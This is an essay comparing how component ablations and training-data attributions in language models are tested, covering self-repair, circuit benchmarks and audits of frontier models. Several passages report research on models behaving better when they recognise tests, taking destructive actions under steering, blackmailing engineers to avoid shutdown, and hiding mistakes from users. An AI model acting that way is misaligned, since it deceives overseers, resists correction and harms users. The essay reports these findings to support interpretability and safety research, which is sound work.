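Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. Every component of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the model reads its prediction from the final total. The direct effect of a head is how much its own contribution raises the logit, or raw score, of the correct next token. They define

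self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the remaining 0.3. In Pythia-1B, many heads showed some self-repair across a million tokens of text, and so did heads in other families of models. Self-repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that for some heads the direct effect barely predicted the result of the ablation. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the direct effect, and the model did better without the head.

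Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the self-repair to LayerNorm, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

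With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5 removed, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the expected drop disappears without any other component reacting. Zero ablation can exaggerate this. Zero-ablating one head in the last attention layer of a smaller Pythia model, where only LayerNorm could compensate, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been raising it too.

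Other components also change their behavior in response to an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured 0.97 logits of repair after ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL, of which 0.51 came from remaining components contributing more to the answer.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that "repair" is the wrong word. They put every ablation on one scale. Take a true statement and a matching false one, and let m be the midpoint of the component's values on the two. Let Δ be its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. Replacing the component's value with v is then a dose of

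λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps the two. If the component from the earlier example has the value 6 on one statement and 4 on the other, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and zero ablation is a dose of −5, far beyond a complete swap.

Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons by different amounts, or doses, and measured what other parts contributed. For 68 of the 81 parts they could test, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. Most of these parts (52 of the 68) were counterweights, which pushed against the main neurons in the normal model and pushed less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted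 at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

The straight lines suggest that the opposition was there all along and that the ablation released it, because a part that switches on only after damage would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. The result may not hold for all self-repair, since the task was narrow and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose link to truth or falsehood was easy to read. They also found the straight line only between a normal signal and a complete swap.

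If a neuron adds 5 to the output and causes other components to subtract 2, ablating it removes both effects and lowers the output by 3. That is the correct counterfactual for the neuron in this network. It is an underestimate only if read as the neuron's direct contribution, which is 5.

### Measuring a whole circuit

To test a claim about a circuit, researchers reverse the usual ablation, keeping the circuit and overriding everything else. If the model still does the task, the circuit was sufficient under that ablation. Faithfulness measures how closely the result resembles the whole model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

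f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the correct answer compared with that of an alternative answer, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If m is 4.0 for the whole network, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful components may do the task better than the whole model. That is good for someone looking for the parts that help, and an error for someone who wants to explain what the model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. Let Cₖ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the connections:

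CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. A faithfulness of 1.2 at some size raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD. The benchmark estimates both scores from ten circuit sizes, ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Averaging over sizes avoids picking a cutoff, which could favour one method over another.

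The benchmark covers four tasks and language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The table shows some of the CMD scores.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
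| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching, several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The version with several steps, which averages slopes measured at a series of points, did best overall, though Edin and colleagues later reported better results with a method that accounts for redundant attention. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. One possible reason is that it takes so many forward passes that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Another is that it tests each connection alone, which was also the weakness of the leave-one-out method that COAR was compared with.

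The last row is harder to interpret. Circuits found with mean ablation scored worse than circuits found with matched prompts, but the benchmark also uses matched prompts to score the circuits. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this. They also built a small model whose true circuit they knew, and there attribution patching found the right connections slightly better with mean ablation than with matched prompts (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect). This is a small difference in one model, but it suggests that part of the advantage of matched prompts in the table comes from using the same ablation to find circuits and to score them.

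### Worse circuits with better scores

A search method can only find good circuits if good circuits get good scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether they do by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. It scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the whole model's. It then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts or, for one task, how often the circuit's answer was correct. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

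They used 14 tasks, four from published studies of language models and ten from small models built to contain a known circuit. In the first experiment, they made the candidate circuits themselves by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of a published or known circuit with other components. With resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4% and 8% of the pairs on the four language-model tasks. On one of these, where the model must give an end year later than a start year, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when they switched to zero ablation. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that scored higher on faithfulness did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

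The second experiment used circuits from four automatic search methods. These are the results for the four language-model tasks.

| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| Attribution patching, several steps | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| Removing connections one by one | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
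| Learning which connections to keep | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The misrankings under resampling are frequent but mostly small. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts, with three random replacements per prompt, so a loss of 1 point can be as few as three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals are probably noise. The large losses came mainly from zero ablation and from the circuits that Geng and colleagues had altered on purpose.

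Their explanation is that overriding the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit, and one circuit may work better than another on the unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, the better circuit then had the higher faithfulness, on new prompts as well. In 60 pairs, restoring signals to about 5% of the receiving components was enough. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so a few close rankings may have flipped by chance.

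Because the test on new prompts also relies on resampling, it cannot prove that resampling is right, though it can show that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

### The same circuit, or a different one

Researchers also compare circuits between models, for example to see whether further training preserved a mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared an ordinary small transformer with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Both models predict the next step of a simple logical proof.

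Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in each model's circuit and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was 0.666, or roughly eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, about the same as for random groups with similar scores (0.155).

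Other findings were more robust. The order of the training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when Sheng and Fu extracted the circuits again or represented attention differently. They also ablated components that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof step but not to the circuits for its simpler parts. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined steps fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler steps stayed at 99.5% or higher. An ablation can therefore reliably show that a set of components matters for a task even when a claim that two models share a circuit fails. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted the circuit, how they broke ties and what a random baseline would score.

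### A stricter test

Gao and colleagues tried to make circuits easier to find and check by training models in which almost all weights are zero (in the sparsest, all but about one in 1,000). They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in Python. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task well when they fixed every other part at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Performance on the task fell severely when they ablated only the circuit, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

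They don't regard this as full proof. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, has two conditions:

- If two values of a component supposedly mean the same thing, swapping one for the other must not change performance.
- If a component is supposedly irrelevant, replacing its value with any value that it takes on ordinary text must not change performance.

Mean ablation is a weaker form of the second condition because it tests only one replacement. A circuit can pass when every other component is held at its average but fail when those components vary as they normally do. Gao and colleagues found that the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and their circuits met the first condition only for some tasks.

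They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural average should hurt a circuit far more often than it helps, so a circuit that still works is unlikely to be an illusion. This is plausible, but the search tries many circuits and keeps those that do well with the averages in place, so it could favour the few that the averages help.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence for one circuit comes from a successful prediction rather than from ablation. The circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Such checks are easier in sparse models, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability.

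### Repeating the test

A defender of ablation can point out that researchers found all of these faults by running more ablations. A hundred thousand extra ablations in a model of Chinchilla's size would cost about $30 and would cover several types of ablation, new prompts and hundreds of random controls. A result that holds up under all of these checks is much stronger evidence than a single measurement.

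In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for the attention heads that Pythia-410M uses to respond to the number of times a symbol appears. They chose heads by two tests: whether setting them to zero removed the response, and whether giving them their average values from the opposite case reproduced it. Zeroing the chosen heads removed 66% to 92% of the response, compared with 2% to 7% for random heads from the same layers. The heads also mattered for symbol counts not used to select them. The researchers then gave the model written reports and asked which of two claims had more support. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

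Random heads may produce weaker signals, so removing them may disturb the model less. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses this by using random changes of the same size as the ablation. In MambaVision, an image model, how other parts compensated depended on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

Repeating ablations can reveal a disagreement between methods without settling it. If zero ablation gives +24 and mean ablation gives −1, measuring both on a thousand more prompts will confirm the two numbers, but researchers will still have to argue for which replacement fits the question.

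### Two kinds of ground truth

Retraining without a set of documents produces a model trained in the ordinary way, so the meaning of the comparison is much clearer. Someone who removes 500 pages still has to choose between training on slightly less text and putting other pages in their place, which is a little like choosing between zero and resampling ablation. But both options produce a network whose parts were trained together, and removing 500 pages hardly changes the size of a large training set. The main source of doubt is the noise between runs, and for a large model it is hard to pay for enough runs to average it out.

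Ablating a component takes little compute and measures the effect exactly, but it can be unclear how to interpret the result. How much this matters depends on the use. Shah and colleagues ablated three filters so that a classifier would recognise a ballpoint pen. The result of such an edit needs no interpretation, because the altered network is the one people will use. But a safety researcher who ablates a head, sees no change in how often a model deceives its users, and concludes that the head plays no part in deception could be wrong. The result would be the same if a second head did the same job, or if another component had been counteracting the first head and did so less once it was removed.

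## Which attributions have been tested on the largest models?

An ablation takes billions of times less compute than a retraining, so researchers should have been able to test component attributions on much larger models than data attributions. The table compares ten pieces of work on this point. The last is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was Anthropic's first safety report to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do.

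| Work | Cause under study | Largest model studied | Largest model with a counterfactual test | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* | pretraining data | 52 billion parameters | none | no retraining |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | pretraining data | 7 billion | 160 million | repeating part of pretraining |
| *MathaMAGICal*, by Lee and colleagues | pretraining data | 152 million | 152 million | repeating 100 training steps |
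| LoRIF, by Li and colleagues | fine-tuning data | 70 billion | 124 million | retraining on random subsets and without single passages |
| MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom | fine-tuning data | 2 billion | 2 billion | repeating fine-tuning |
| Concept Influence, by Kowal and colleagues | fine-tuning data | 8 billion | 8 billion | repeating fine-tuning |
| COAR, by Shah and colleagues | components | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | ablating random sets of components |
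| MIB, by Mueller and colleagues | components | 8 billion | 8 billion | ablating everything outside a circuit |
| AtP\*, by Kramár and colleagues | components | 12 billion | 12 billion | activation patching |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Anthropic | components | not public | the same model | steering chosen internal features |

The largest models used to test attribution have 160 million parameters for pretraining data, 8 billion for fine-tuning data, and 12 billion for systematic tests of components. The only test on a frontier model, Claude, was also a test of components. We would expect this order from the difference in cost. But 8 billion and 12 billion are close, and the test on Claude covered a few chosen features, whereas COAR, for example, was tested on how well it predicted the effects of many random ablations.

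### From attention heads to training texts

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence looked for the training texts that cause a language model to develop a particular attention head. They mainly studied induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Mary Okafor" appears near the start and "Mary" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor".

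They scored each training text z with a modified influence function:

score(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

Here f measures how strongly the head itself pushes towards the right token when a random sequence appears twice, whereas the usual formula takes f from the model's output on some query. The gradients and the Hessian H cover only the head's own weights, which makes the calculation much smaller. A positive score means giving the text more weight should strengthen the head.

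Induction heads form quickly and early. In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, the team studied training steps 1,000 to 1,999. They scored all 1,024,000 texts from those steps and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. Then they repeated the training with the same settings, data order and seed, but blocked the model from learning from the selected texts. They ran similar tests on models with 31 million, 70 million and 160 million parameters.

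Blocking the top-ranked texts delayed or weakened the head, while blocking the same number of random texts had almost no effect. Duplicating the top-ranked texts made the head form sooner. Many of the top-ranked texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, code and strings of meaningless characters. To check whether any repetitive text would have worked as well, the team made a comparison set with the same repeated word sequences and similar sources. The texts chosen by influence score still strengthened the head more.

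These real counterfactuals show what determines when induction heads form, not whether they form. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the selected texts, and they continued to develop even when the team blocked 95% of the texts in a window. When the team swapped high-scoring texts from one period for high-scoring texts from another, the replacements worked too. An auditor asking which documents gave the finished model its induction heads would have to conclude that nearly all of the training data contributed.

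The team also measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. It rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads, and the team present this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. This evidence is less direct than an ablation would provide, because removing texts affects the whole network, and the same texts could have strengthened in-context learning through other parts of it. The team accept that hidden common causes remain possible. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads grew weaker after the change in data while others grew stronger, so the effect on one head was a poor guide to the effect on the whole mechanism.

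One result suggests that small models can help choose data for larger ones. The team used another language model to extract patterns from the texts ranked highest for Pythia-14M and to write programs that generate new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest model, the score rose by 9.8% with patterns found using Pythia-14M, but by only 2.6% with patterns found using the largest model itself.

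For OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the paper gives only examples of top-ranked texts, including lists of nearly identical drug names, tables of months and values, and fragments of web code. The team consider these more abstract than the repetitions found for Pythia-14M. Such texts could plausibly train induction heads, but in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a plausible-looking ranking barely predicted the results of retraining.

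They explain the lack of a test by the "immense computational cost of full retraining at this scale". But for each test on the Pythia models, they reran only a window of training, which for the 160-million-parameter model was 800 steps, or about 1.7 billion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations and would cost around $160 at the prices used earlier. On the older A100 chips the team used, running at a quarter of their peak speed, it would take about 250 GPU-hours.

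Three such runs (one on all the data, one without the top-ranked texts, and one without randomly chosen texts) would take about 750 GPU-hours. Scoring took 384 GPU-hours for this model, and the team reports about 800 for all its training and evaluation. A larger model might need a longer window, and training it requires more engineering. Still, the test would probably have doubled the project's compute rather than multiplying it by thousands. The compute required kept a university team from running the test, but it would be a small amount for a company.

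### Interventions on Claude

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. Researchers can then steer the model by adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs. This requires training the autoencoder once, but not retraining the model.

Anthropic used steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself rather than in a smaller model. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and features related to evaluations became active more often. When the researchers steered against this awareness, the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. This suggests that some of its good behaviour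 in tests depended on recognising them.

In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to one another and to an output, among its tools for investigating the model. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical commentary on that report, describes how suppressing directions representing awareness of being tested increased misaligned behaviour, most of all cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator.

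*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that steering with directions for pleasant emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while steering with directions for unpleasant emotions had the opposite effect. Few people would have guessed the sign of these effects from seeing that the directions were active, which is a good argument for intervening instead of only observing.

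Attributions still commonly rest on observation. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of simulated tasks, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice, and 43% of transcripts reached it, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A judge's view that a state influenced a choice is an attribution, and someone could test it by suppressing the state and rerunning the task. This test requires no training, so the cost of retraining cannot explain why a company would omit it.

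Interpretability tools can also lead researchers to relevant training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They applied this method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

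This explanation is convincing because the faulty examples teach exactly the observed mistake. A counterfactual test would repeat that stage of training without them. But finding and deleting the faulty examples is worthwhile whatever the test would show, so a developer has little reason to pay for it.

### Explaining a frontier model by its data

The largest published application of influence functions to pretraining data in the table is the 2023 work led by Anthropic researchers, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, a later overview, calls it a milestone and reports that for large models the most influential texts were related to the output in meaning rather than just sharing its keywords. Anthropic describes influence as an approximation to how a training example affects the final parameters. The researchers didn't retrain the 52-billion-parameter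 model to check the approximation.

Scoring an entire pretraining set with this method takes a forward and a backward pass over every document, about as much compute as one pass of training. For Apertus, this would cost around $15 million before any scores were tested. Later work has focused on making the calculation faster. When LoRIF was applied to a 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples instead of the pretraining data.

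Work on the largest models has only assumed that influence functions work as intended. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, say the same of earlier evaluations at the pretraining level in general, which is too strong given the experiments on Pythia. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with controlled differences in the data, and tested three influence methods on grammar and factual knowledge. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they often lacked the property under study, and they were relevant in different ways for grammar and for factual knowledge. A researcher who reads the top-ranked texts for a 52-billion-parameter model therefore can't assume that each one shows directly what the model learned from it.

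In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI took a different approach to investigate why its models had started mentioning goblins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

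The reward applied only when the model was told to be nerdy, but during training its mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread. It also found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suggests that the model's own answers had carried the habit into later training data.

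Several kinds of evidence point to the same cause, but OpenAI doesn't report a controlled comparison that repeated the training with only the reward removed. Goblin use in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the company retired the personality, but that shows the effect of the instructions on a finished model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but a new model also differs from the old one in many other ways.

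Anthropic has made a broader claim about data to explain why models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Its researchers reported this behaviour in 2025, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem, which had surfaced during the training of Claude 4, in *Teaching Claude Why*. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now thinks the main source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival. The researchers wrote that the model "most likely learned" the behaviour through science fiction stories. Their caution is appropriate because testing the claim directly would mean pretraining a comparable model without such stories. Training the behaviour away afterwards would not show where it came from.

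### Pretraining again without the data

A few groups have repeated pretraining at a substantial scale with one subject removed from the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of the models. At the prices used earlier, each run would cost about $52,000. These are among the largest published pretraining runs used to compare models trained with and without a chosen part of the data.

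Their filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong version removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining text and 9.36% of the text for a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

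The filtered models scored much lower on multiple-choice questions about the subject, which serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The removed documents therefore contained most of what the model would have learned about the subject. But the filter was deliberately broad and removed a lot of ordinary biology, so the experiment can't show which documents mattered. It also covers only a few possible removals. An LDS test with 100 half-size subsets would take as much compute as fifty full runs and cost about $2.6 million.

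The experiment also shows why a data counterfactual is worth the compute. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Both can stop a model from answering dangerous questions, so a test of answers may not distinguish them. But the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as models given such safeguards after training.

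At the other extreme, *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports a test of a single pretraining example. Two training runs had bit-for-bit identical weights at step 199, and then their data differed in one row of one batch. This moved the final weights a long way without producing a very different kind of solution. The final weights were 44.1% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds, but the loss barrier between them (how much the loss rises along a straight line from one set of weights to the other) was only 3.0% as high as between seeds.

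### Cost and its rivals

Developers keep most pretraining data secret, which could explain the missing tests just as well as cost. But open data has not been enough to get them done. Anyone can obtain the training data of Pythia, OLMo and Apertus, yet the attribution work on OLMo-2-7B relied on reading the top-ranked texts, and the work on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B relied on tail-patch scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and validated the results by training 270 models with different groups of data removed. Each model had only 67 million parameters. The paper states that the same validation at a larger scale was beyond the researchers' compute budget, and that the influential texts might differ for larger models.

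Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining. The largest model in the table with a data counterfactual has 160 million parameters for pretraining and 8 billion for fine-tuning, the same size as the largest model in MIB. This is the strongest evidence that compute matters. The comparison is imperfect because researchers who fine-tune a model usually choose the data themselves, so they have access to the data as well as needing less compute. But open pretraining data alone did not lead to tests at that scale, so the saving in compute probably accounts for much of the difference.

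Papers that cover both data and component attribution make it less likely that people who study components simply care more about causal tests. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* checks its data claims by retraining, and in Pythia-14M it also sets the induction head to zero to confirm that the model needs it for copying. For large models, the paper stops retraining and gives cost as the reason. However, it doesn't report ablating the heads in OLMo-2-7B either, which would have taken seconds. The paper's question about that model was where the heads came from, which an ablation could not have answered.

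Kowal and colleagues also combined the two sides, and had no such difficulty because they studied fine-tuning. With several simplifications, including leaving out the Hessian, their score for how much a training example strengthens a direction v becomes roughly

v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

where a stands for the model's internal activity. This is how much further the training answer lies along the direction than the answer the model would have given. The simplest version drops the second term. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the version with the difference 142 seconds, and the simplest 57 seconds. Kowal and colleagues could check all three by repeating the fine-tuning, and found that the shortcuts often did about as well as influence functions. Here the same researchers, working on the same models, tested an attribution to data as directly as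 others test an attribution to components.

Anthropic has the weights, data and code of its own models, so access is not an obstacle. Its researchers tested features in Claude by intervening on them, but computed influence scores for a 52-billion-parameter model without retraining it. The company could afford such a retraining, but testing pretraining data attribution this way costs too much for the value of the result, even for a company with billions of dollars to spend on compute.

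### Large models and strict tests

The component tests on the largest models are not the most rigorous ones. Data attribution has had a strict quantitative score since Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023, while MIB, the shared benchmark for circuits, appeared in 2025. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still saw a need for standardised evaluation and proposed a framework with five dimensions. Component research lagged even though its tests take less compute than retraining, so easier testing does not automatically produce rigorous standards. The compute needed for retraining may even have encouraged data researchers to agree on a score, because nobody had enough to repeat the experiment for every new method.

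The published steering results for Claude show that changing certain directions changes certain behaviours, but they don't measure how well attribution scores would predict the effect of a new, randomly chosen ablation. COAR was tested this way on GPT-2 and Phi-2, and MAGIC achieved a correlation of 0.97 on the equivalent test for fine-tuning data on Gemma-2B. By this standard, the best-tested attribution in the table is MAGIC's data attribution on a model with 2 billion parameters.

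The price of an ablation doesn't explain why the systematic comparisons stop at 12 billion parameters either, since a hundred random ablations in a model of Chinchilla's size would cost about three cents. They stop there partly because a company preparing to release a model wants to settle a particular safety question, and a general score for the attribution method is of little use to it. University researchers are more interested in such scores, but they have no access to the weights of closed models, and they need several GPUs just to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

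Compute still limits some component tests. Kramár and colleagues ran their systematic comparison on the Pythia models, which are smaller than Chinchilla. Lack of access to Chinchilla's weights is unlikely to be the reason, since they all worked at Google DeepMind, which had trained it. A single test that needs little compute is enough to check one claim about a component, but comparing methods thoroughly can take millions of tests.

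### What an auditor can test

Suppose an auditor with access to a deployed model's weights finds that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. To find out which part of the model causes this behavior, the auditor can suppress a feature or head, rerun the same tasks and count how often the model still hides a mistake. The auditor can compare the result with the effect of suppressing random features of the same strength, and can suppress several parts together to reveal whether some act as backups for others. The results may be hard to interpret, but they apply to the deployed model itself, and the auditor can repeat the test as often as necessary.

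To find out which data caused the model to hide mistakes, the auditor first has to know when the behaviour began. If earlier checkpoints show that it began in fine-tuning, the developer can repeat that stage without the suspected examples. If it began in reinforcement learning, the developer can repeat that stage without a suspected reward, although this will also change the training data the model generates. If it began in pretraining, the auditor will usually have to settle for small models, influence scores and a search of the text. The auditor should then present the result as a hypothesis, even if the connection between the identified documents and the behaviour looks obvious.

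Auditors may be able to detect a fault in a model without its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked automated investigators to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators given written descriptions of the model's internal activity did better than those without them, and could succeed even without seeing the training data. Finding the fault's source in the data is a separate task.

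People outside the company usually can't begin that task. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose details such as the sources and owners of their training datasets and the number and types of data points. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic and its competitors don't seem to take the law seriously. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says, for example, that the company may train on conversations if users allow it. Outsiders can learn from such a document what kinds of text went into a model, but they can't use it to pick out 500 travel pages and ask for a model trained without them.
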